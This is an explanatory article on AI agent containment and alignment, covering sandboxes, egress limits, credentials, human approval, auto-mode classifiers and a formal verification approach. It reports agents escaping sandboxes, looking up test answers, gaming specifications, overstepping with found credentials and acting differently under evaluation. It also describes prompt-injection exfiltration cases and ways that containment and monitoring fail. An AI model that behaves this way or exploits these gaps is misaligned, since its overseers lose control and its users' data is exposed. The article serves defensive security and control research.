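# Containment and Alignment of AI Agents, and What Audits of Each Cover

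## Two questions about an AI agent: what it tries to do and what it can reach

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write and run code, sort email, file expense claims and pay refunds. To judge whether an agent is safe to use, people can examine its alignment and its containment. Alignment is the extent to which the model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, and the word also refers to the work of achieving this. Containment is the set of technical limits on what the agent can do. Software outside the model enforces these limits regardless of the model's goals.

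### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent as models and tools running in a loop to achieve a goal. He points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model changes nothing in the world; the effects come from the tools. The loop starts when the model receives a task and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request to use one of them in a set format, for instance to open a file or look up an order. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is done or the agent stops to ask a person.

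*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that handles receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before it tries again. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The environment is the place where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

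Usage of "harness" varies. In that post, Anthropic uses it mainly for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it for all the scaffolding around the model, including the loop and the tools. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) has a similarly broad definition but separates the harness from the environment. The broad sense is more useful for questions of containment because it includes the places where software can reject a request.

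Most tools also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. An agent that files expenses may hold a token for the expense system, and it can do whatever that token permits, whether or not the task calls for it. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, send or trigger with its access. Some engineers call the possible damage its "blast radius". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists privileges among an agent's key attributes. It urges strict adherence to least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access the current task needs.

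### Why one answer does not settle the other

An alignment assessment tests or analyses what a model tries to do and why. An examiner can determine much of an agent's reach without using the model, by reading the permission settings, listing the credentials and trying a forbidden connection by hand. Replacing the model leaves those permissions unchanged, and giving the same model an administrator's token extends its reach without changing its goals.

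| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Well aligned** | A calendar bot sees only the meetings of the person who asks. A mistake affects one calendar. | The same bot can read everyone's meetings. It behaves well, but a mistake or a trick can leak the whole company's diary. |
| **Badly aligned** | An agent with orders to maximise a server's uptime tries to switch off security updates, because updates force reboots. It has no permission to do so, and the attempt fails. | The same agent has administrator rights. The updates stop, and the server stays up with its security holes open. |

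Both wide-reach examples come from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and the narrow versions differ only in access. The agencies class the uptime agent's behaviour as specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way that goes against its purpose. Nothing bad happens in the bottom-left cell's deployment, but the model will have the same tendencies in the next one, where somebody may give it more access.

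An instruction in the prompt that forbids refunds above 100 dollars works only as well as the model complies, while a check in the payment software limits refunds even if the model doesn't comply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems through which users set permissions for agents, and puts those with no known enforcement, which rely on the agent's best-effort compliance, in a separate category. Permissions in that category are a matter of alignment rather than containment.

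A limit can also be enforced perfectly and still be the wrong limit. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a user who books through a specialist travel service, and it would still let the agent send airlines the details of a user who never wants to share them. Containment limits what an agent can do, but somebody still has to know what the user wants. *Containment Verification* (2026), which approaches the problem from the security side, offers a guarantee that does not depend on the model's alignment, but it also describes the resulting layer as "not a complete safety solution".

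The distinction predates today's agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which influences what it wants to do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* draws the contrast in much the same words. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading guide to the book, adds that confining an AI seems mostly to gain time, though it allows that this may be too pessimistic. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom concluded that the question is which set of methods suits the situation rather than which single method is best.

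### Three causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into three groups by their source. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The person may want to get round an annoying check, or may order a destructive command without understanding it. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The article reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that restricts files, programs and network connections) to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The third source is external attackers, who work through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses. Their best-known method is prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent reads acts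 on it as an instruction. For example, an email might tell an inbox assistant to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

Model misbehaviour is the only one of these causes that involves the model's own goals, and even then some of the harm is simply error. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes, such as misreading a situation, but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. What an agent can reach therefore depends partly on the model's skill and persistence, so the two questions are not fully independent. A sandbox with an undiscovered hole will contain an agent that never looks for one, but a more capable or persistent agent may find it and reach more than its settings suggest.

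Alignment training helps against misuse and attack because a well-trained model may refuse a harmful request or recognise an injected instruction, but it helps less when the request looks ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that has broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to do what they could not do themselves. A more suspicious model might have questioned the request about the logs, but an agent without write access to them could not have carried it out.

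The US standards agency NIST divides the risks differently. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks that use hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that behave dangerously, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. Backdoors are hard to place in Anthropic's scheme because an outsider may plant one, but it then becomes a property of the model, and an assessor would have to look for it there.

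The cause matters much less for containment. Anthropic's engineers note that if a credential never enters the sandbox, no user, inventive model or attacker can extract it from there. An egress control, which limits where data and requests may go from inside a system, also applies regardless of motive.

### Likelihood times damage

The same engineers split the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. In its simplest form the expected loss is a product:

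expected monthly loss = tasks per month × chance of error per task × loss per error

Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 50,000 tasks a month and errs once in 10,000 tasks, or five times a month on average. If the payment software refuses any refund above 100 dollars, those five errors cost at most 500 dollars. Without the cap, the loss depends on how much the agent can pay out. If each error sends 20,000 dollars because the agent enters part of an order number as the amount, the five errors cost 100,000 dollars.

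Alignment work makes errors less likely, and containment limits the damage each error does. If better training cut the error rate to a tenth, the uncapped agent would lose an average of 10,000 dollars a month, or one 20,000-dollar error every two months. That is still twenty times what the capped agent loses without the better training. With both the training and the cap, the average loss would fall to 50 dollars a month.

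One drawback of the cap is that refunds above 100 dollars now need a person, even when the customer is clearly owed the money. The cap also leaves the number of errors at five, and it does not prevent the harm an agent does by wrongly refusing a refund. Alignment and containment also overlap, since a model that pauses to ask when an amount looks odd limits damage too.

An error rate from ordinary work is also a poor guide to what happens under attack, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In the worst case for the shop, an attacker finds a wording that works every time and turns all 50,000 tasks into wrong refunds. With refunds capped at 100 dollars each, the shop loses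 5 million dollars, so a limit on each refund does not limit the total. Brooker proposes a tighter rule for a refund agent, which allows only one refund per order and none above the original purchase price. The shop can then be sure that total refunds will never exceed what customers paid, without knowing anything about the latest injection technique.

Anthropic's engineers report that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with the models' capabilities and access. A year earlier, they write, the company would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. A better model can therefore leave an organisation with more risk than before if people, reassured by its good record, widen its access faster than its error rate falls.

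### Tests, assessments, audits and monitoring

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides usable terms for the ways of checking all this. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. A verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A test, in everyday use, is a single trial whose result can be used in any of these.

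A test of the refund agent might send the payment software a request for 101 dollars and check whether the software refuses it. An alignment assessment could run the agent through a thousand simulated customers and analyse why it went wrong with some of them. A containment audit examines everything the agent can reach and whether the limits on that reach hold, with evidence that someone outside the team can check. "Containment audit" is a descriptive label, not the name of an established standard.

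Tests of alignment can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it among the risks of agents. Tests of a payment cap don't have this problem, because the payment software applies the same rule to a tester's request as to any other.

Monitoring means watching an agent's reasoning or actions to flag or stop them. It doesn't change the model's goals or the agent's permissions, and it reduces the damage only if a person or system intervenes before the harm is complete. If an alarm halts the refund agent after its second error of the month, the capped loss falls from 500 dollars to 200. The agencies recommend monitoring all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, but warn that agents can work faster than people can watch. Brundage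 and colleagues use "continuous monitoring" differently, to mean watching for changes, such as an update to the model or the software around it, that might invalidate an earlier audit. They think an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Different organisations are usually responsible for the two questions. The developer trains the model and is best placed to assess its alignment. The deployer puts an agent built on that model to use and decides most of the agent's credentials and permissions. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to developers and leave companies that only deploy to separate, deployment-level assessments. They also warn against "abstraction error", which is judging a whole system from one part of it. Anthropic gives a case that fits this description, in which an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a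 badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. An assessment of the model alone would miss all three weaknesses, and often only the deployer can find them.

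## How agents are contained in working products

The agents that people most often run on their own computers are coding agents, which write programs, run them and fix what fails. Without added limits, such an agent has all the permissions of the person who starts it. This is the starting point for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as the engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Developers use several mechanisms to remove some of those permissions, but each leaves gaps. The table's last row covers work on the model itself, which makes harmful actions less likely but doesn't rule any out.

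| Mechanism | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Writing outside chosen folders; network connections, if the sandbox blocks them | Damage inside the chosen folders and, in many products, reading files elsewhere |
| Virtual machine | Access to anything on the host computer that the user has not shared | Damage to the shared folders and misuse of connected services |
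| File access mode | Writing or deleting, depending on the mode | Whatever the mode still permits, usually reading |
| Egress control | Connections to addresses that are not on the list | Everything a program can do at a listed address |
| Credential outside the sandbox | Theft of the credential | Use of the service through the software that holds the credential |
| Narrow, revocable token | Actions beyond the token's scope, and all use after revocation | Harm within the scope until somebody revokes the token |
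| Human approval | Actions that an attentive person recognises as harmful | Whatever a tired or inexpert person approves |
| Training, system prompts, classifiers | Many harmful attempts, but no particular one for certain | Any action that the model or classifier misjudges |

### Sandboxes, virtual machines and file access

In a process sandbox, the operating system runs the agent's command with fewer rights than the user has, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. On Apple computers, Codex and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code both use a built-in sandboxing facility called Seatbelt. So does the code editor Cursor, as Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. Cursor generates the sandbox rules from the user's and administrator's settings. Some of the rules stop the agent from changing Cursor's configuration files,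 because it might otherwise loosen its own limits.

Windows has no ready-made way to contain an agent that may run any developer tool, so OpenAI built its own. The first version changed the network settings so that common tools would fail to connect, but a program that ignored those settings could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and expected even benign programs to bypass it. The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account and uses a firewall rule to block that account's outgoing connections, but someone with administrator rights has to approve the installation. A product sheet could have described both versions as having no network access, although only the second enforced it.

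A sandbox can be too strict for legitimate work, such as building a program, or too loose to protect valuable files inside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found one of these problems in 41 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Some products offer to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off. Of the six products the paper compared, Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default with this kind of fallback. Users had to turn the sandbox on in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, and OpenCode had none. The reports can't show how common such accidents are, since people rarely post about uneventful sessions.

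The model also needs information about the sandbox to work well in it. In Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying the same blocked command until the engineers changed the error message to show which limit had blocked it. An agent that never hits a sandbox limit can still do more than its user wanted. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that went beyond the task without leaving the workspace the practitioners had opened to them.

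A virtual machine isolates an agent more fully than a process sandbox does. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, and programs inside it see only what the user shares from the host. A process sandbox relies on the same kernel as the rest of the user's machine. Betts and colleagues still rejected virtual machines on Apple computers because they start slowly and use a lot of memory. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex has to work on the user's actual project with their actual tools. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

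File access modes further limit what an agent can do with the files it can see. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, lets a user share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. By default, Codex can write only in the current project but can read almost anywhere. Such wide read access is a risk because once an agent has read a password file, only the limit on outgoing connections keeps the contents on the machine.

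Among the 207 cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack in the study by Zhong and colleagues, 44% involved unwanted writing, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Forbidding deletion would do little about unwanted writing, which can destroy a file just as completely. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases ended in at least partly permanent loss. The researchers therefore built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Undoing changes helps with writing and deletion, but not with secrets that have already left the machine.

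### Network limits, credentials and tokens

Egress control usually relies on a proxy or gateway, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. In the cloud design that Brooker describes, the agent's environment blocks every connection except the one to the gateway. The gateway controls which tools the agent can use and checks each call against a written policy. Codex takes a simpler approach on a user's machine, where commands have no network access unless the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that web searches use a stored index by default instead of live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to plant instructions. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

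When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows the agent to reach expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. These rules control where the agent can send data, but not what it sends or what the receiving service does with it, unless a proxy also examines the requests.

The simplest way to protect credentials is to keep them out of the environment where the agent's code runs. OpenAI warns developers in *Sandbox security* that the code an agent writes can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment. In an early design of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies, that code ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the replacement, which keeps the credentials for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy fetches the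 right credential and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness receives it. Docker's sandbox product, described in *Credentials*, gives the agent a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real value to outgoing requests.

These arrangements prevent theft of the credential but not misuse of the service. An agent whose email password sits behind a proxy cannot reveal the password, but it can still send email. The cloud version of Codex makes the secrets that users configure available only while the environment is being set up. OpenAI removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can neither reveal nor use them. This works only for tasks that don't need the secret after setup.

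Short-lived tokens with few permissions also limit misuse. Each Cowork session gets a token with a narrower scope than the user's own, and an administrator can revoke it without locking the user out. Narrow permissions may stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, and researchers have begun to measure this effect. Anthropic's engineers didn't think narrow tokens were enough for Managed Agents, because choosing a scope means assuming what the model can't do with a limited token, and that becomes less safe to assume as models improve. Keeping the token out of the sandbox doesn't depend on that assumption.

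### Human approval and approval fatigue

Claude Code started with the simplest form of supervision. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, its engineers saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Users approved about 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

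Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but that would not explain why they refused less often later in the session.

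People seem to read some requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users can often judge whether a plan is the right way to do the job without knowing what each command does. Anthropic's earlier usage data also suggest that users pay attention to what the agent does. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

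Frequent permission requests can leave an agent with more access than it would have had under a looser rule. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes similar habits among Codex users. Some switch to full access, and in OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python", which can run almost any code. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off.

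Even an expert who reads every request would approve some harmful commands. Zhong and colleagues point out that the user sees the text of a command, but its effect on files depends on the programs it calls and the state of the machine. For example, a routine command to build a project can run code from a compromised component that the user has never seen.

### Work on the model

System prompts and project instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them. For rules that must hold, NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends a sandbox or a hook. A hook is a small program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. Brooker thinks careful prompting greatly improves an agent's success rate and cost, but that it can't guarantee safety because people use agents precisely for their ability to find solutions that nobody specified.

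For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents and compared eight of them with versions from three months earlier. They found that rules about behaviour had been moving from the prompt to configuration files. This makes the rules easier to inspect, but a configuration file limits the agent only if software enforces it.

A classifier is harder to categorize as containment than a sandbox is. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model makes most of the approval decisions that the user would otherwise make. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Like a sandbox, the classifier works outside the agent and can stop an action.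 But it has to judge what the user wanted, and its decision may change if the same request is worded differently.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, but this figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the 17% it missed amount to about nine. An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for instance by using a credential it found. The cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, most of them presumably harmless.

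The classifier did better than the 1,053 human testers, stopping 89% of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. The engineers who built it consider it a large improvement for someone who had turned off permission requests, but arguably worse for someone who reads each one carefully. Trębacz and colleagues are also cautious about OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which testers managed to mislead, and do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

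Training can produce very strong tendencies. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's mid-2026 models in auto mode. With auto mode and all permission requests off, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models rather than auto mode's classifier. The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, which the attackers had tuned against an older Claude model. Attacks tuned against the current models might succeed more often.

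### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers described how the company contains Claude in three products. They chose each product's boundary mainly by what the agent needs to access and how well users can judge what it is doing.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that sits between a program and the server's kernel. This design mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers separate from each other. The code cannot touch the user's computer, but this also means Claude can't work directly on the user's own files. The container's files disappear after the session, so Claude has no lasting workspace.

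Claude Code is of little use without those files, so its boundary is a sandbox on the user's machine. Inside it, the agent can read files and write in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84% where people used it, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. Anthropic lets the user decide on exceptions because a developer can usually assess them.

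An office worker can't be expected to do that, so Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine whose limits do not depend on approvals. Only the folder that the user selects and a Claude settings folder are visible inside. In the first version, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. Claude Code has a component outside its sandbox that determines whether the sandbox applies to each command, and a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

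Anthropic later loosened Cowork's design for practical reasons. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so the engineers moved the agent's control loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. They judge the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and connections are available to any code the agent runs. They also moved local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software, to the host, where the virtual machine's limits don't apply and administrators decide which connectors to permit.

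### Failures in operation

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences compare an action with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the request. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. A limit on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer, and a file boundary around the credentials would have kept Claude from reading them. All 25 runs used the same text, so the result doesn't show how often such requests succeed in general.

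In another case, outside researchers found that data could leave Cowork through a permitted destination. Cowork needs Anthropic's service to function, so the service's address was on the allowed list. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to send other files from the shared folder to an outsider's account at that service. The egress control let the files through because the address was on the list. The engineers concluded that allowing an address gives access to every function available there, including ones the product never needed. They now let a request through only if it carries the token issued to the virtual machine that sent it.

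Another weakness was that Claude Code read a project's settings before the user had decided whether to trust the folder, so a stranger's project could run code without the user's approval. Outsiders reported three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic fixed them by loading the settings only after the user accepts. Testers who started with the sandbox already running would have missed all three.

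Cowork's isolation also caused trouble for customers' security teams. Companies commonly run software that monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software detects the virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what Claude does inside it. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. A stronger boundary can therefore make it harder for the deployer to notice harm inside it.

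The standard components in these products held, including gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines. The flaws were in the code Anthropic had written around them, such as the proxy that checked only the address. The cases are few, but there is good reason to expect this pattern, because attackers have been testing the standard components for years.

### OpenAI's design for Codex

OpenAI sets similar boundaries, but the cloud version of Codex separates setup from the agent's work. Both happen in containers that OpenAI manages. Network access and secrets are available during setup, before the agent starts. By default, the agent then works offline and without the secrets. A deployer can turn internet access back on, which makes it possible for data to leave the container.

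On a user's machine, the sandbox limits where Codex can write and whether it can connect to the network, and an approval policy determines when it has to ask to exceed those limits. Barbaste and colleagues rate Codex's safety controls as the most extensive among their eleven agents, with policy rules, an automatic reviewer and a sandbox for three operating systems. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, is at the other extreme and limits only cost and the number of steps. Reading source code can confirm that controls exist, but it gives less certainty about how they hold up under attack.

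OpenAI sets requirements that its own employees cannot override, including that Codex must run inside the sandbox. This addresses the habit of switching to full access. The company also collects logs of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When security software raises an alert, an AI system uses these logs to work out what the user asked for and passes its analysis to the security team. Customers can export similar records, but the export is off by default.

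Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others, and Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission requests. These figures don't show which product's sandbox works better, because the products originally required permission for different actions and the companies counted different events. Only about a third of requests on the platforms that Cursor supports ran in the sandbox.

### Company accounts and outside tests

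Only the developer can see how users behave across millions of sessions, why engineers rejected a design, and what went wrong in internal exercises. Anthropic's descriptions of its own failures are credible partly because they are unflattering. But it chose which failures to describe, and it gives no rate of harm per session. It may also miss some harm. Its engineers note that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

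Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contained only flagged sessions from users who share their data, so these are not rates for all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment with paid testers avoids that problem because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

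The programmer Simon Willison (2026) often complains that sandbox products lack thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can test the boundary. Their findings apply to the published version and its settings, which a customer may have changed.

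*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports outside tests of this kind on four open-source personal assistants, mostly with the recommended settings. None withstood all 16 attack scenarios. OpenClaw, the best known, failed every one, and IronClaw, a version built for security, failed seven. Nanobot passed all five sandbox tests once the researchers enabled its optional sandbox, but it still sent messages to people it had no reason to contact. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with two other models, most attacks still worked, which suggests the weaknesses were in the software around the model. They left out coding agents because the makers of those agents control the environment more tightly, so the results neither confirm nor contradict what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own products.

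## Proofs and controlled tests of limits on agents

Failures in working products show where a limit had a gap, but a product without reported failures may still have undiscovered gaps. For stronger evidence, researchers either prove mathematically that a limit holds or measure in an experiment how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks. Both methods draw on ideas from the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and ran programs that strangers had written.

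### Least privilege and the confinement problem

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, which says that every program and every user of a computer system should have only the privileges they need for their work. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that when a privilege is misused, fewer programs could be responsible, so investigators have fewer to audit.

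Least privilege is one of eight design principles in the paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Another is complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object. A third is fail-safe defaults, in which the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate use and soon draws a complaint, while an error in a list of prohibitions wrongly allows access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

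Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, a designer has to show that every possible threat has been foreseen. They thought too narrow a focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

Two years earlier, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had considered a customer who runs a service program that someone else wrote. Even if the access controls work perfectly and the service can read only what the customer gives it, it can still harm the customer by not doing what its owner advertised, or by passing the customer's data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first harm short of certifying the program, but wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a complaint,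 while a leak usually leaves no sign. He called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

An AI agent is a service in this sense, since a user gives it files and can't be sure what it will do with them. Lampson's solution doesn't require knowing the program's internals. He wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" on it while it runs. Containment is likewise a constraint on a running agent, whereas alignment is a property of the agent itself.

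Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is something the service can write and its owner can read later, such as a file. A legitimate channel exists for a good reason but can carry extra information. In his example, the amount on the service's bill could encode a few bits of the customer's data. A covert channel, such as the service's effect on the computer's speed, was never meant to carry information. The leak from Anthropic's Cowork used a legitimate channel, because the files left through an address the product needed.

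Forbidding the service to call any other program would close all these channels, but Lampson considered this quite impractical. As a workable rule, he proposed that every program the service calls be either trusted or itself confined. The trusted programs then have to block every channel, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

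### A proof that covers every possible action

A tester can send a payment system requests for 101 dollars, 5,000 dollars and a negative amount, but a proof can cover every amount. *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, applies such a proof to the software layer between a model and the outside world. The proof has four steps.

The first is to fix the list of actions an agent can take. Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, and gave it an interface with four types of action. Nothing happens unless the model's output takes one of these forms. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and use only approved tools, and stops it after a set number of steps.

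Next, they replace the model with a procedure that has no content. The proof software must assume this procedure can return any action the interface can express, in any order. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the model's training, instructions or goals, and it applies equally to a helpful model, a hostile one and a random number generator.

They then describe the layer twice, once as a simple specification of safe behaviour and once in detail, as the framework operates. They prove that the specification never produces a forbidden effect, whatever action comes in. They also prove that the two descriptions start in matching states, and that if they match before an action, they still match after it. It follows by induction that they match after any number of actions, so the detailed version is as safe as the simple one:

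for every sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, …, each resulting effect e₁, e₂, e₃, … complies with the policy

Finally, a computer checks the proof. Moon and Varshney wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny also translates the verified code into runnable Python. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

Specifications of this kind have traditionally taken experts a great deal of work. In this project Claude models wrote them, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. The model that drafted the safety property couldn't see the code, because a model that sees the code might just describe what it already does, which would be true but useless. Further checks confirmed that the proof failed when someone removed its substance or introduced a plausible error. But in a comparison run where the model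 could see the code, it left one field of the specification empty, and the safety rule about that field became true because there was nothing for it to apply to. All the checks still passed, so they can miss a valid proof that protects nothing.

The guarantee also assumes, without proving, that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified layer. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, and it is the same as Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation. If the agent can also reach the network some other way, the theorem doesn't apply to what it does there. The proof also doesn't cover the Python runtime, operating system, sandbox or hardware beneath the layer. The paper mentions Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that had existed for almost ten years before anyone disclosed it, and recommends running the verified layer inside a sandbox for this reason.

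A deployed system can be unsafe because the proof fails, an effect bypasses the layer, or the policy omits something the operator wanted. Dafny reports a failed proof, but people have to look for bypasses and omissions.

The guarantee is more useful when the list of allowed actions is narrow. If one approved tool can run any shell command, the policy permits almost everything a computer can do, and coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code need that kind of tool. The proof has so far covered two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true at the boundary they modelled, but a more capable model may be better at finding effects outside that boundary.

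### Contracts on effects

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, consider agents that look for security holes in a client's systems. Training such an agent to refuse attacks would make it useless, because its job requires them. An attack is acceptable only if the client authorised that attack on that target. The operator therefore writes a contract, and a monitor checks five conditions before each action takes effect.

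| Condition | In the paper's example |
|---|---|
| The target is in scope | Only subdomains of example.com |
| The contract allows this kind of action | Only web requests that fetch a page or its headers |
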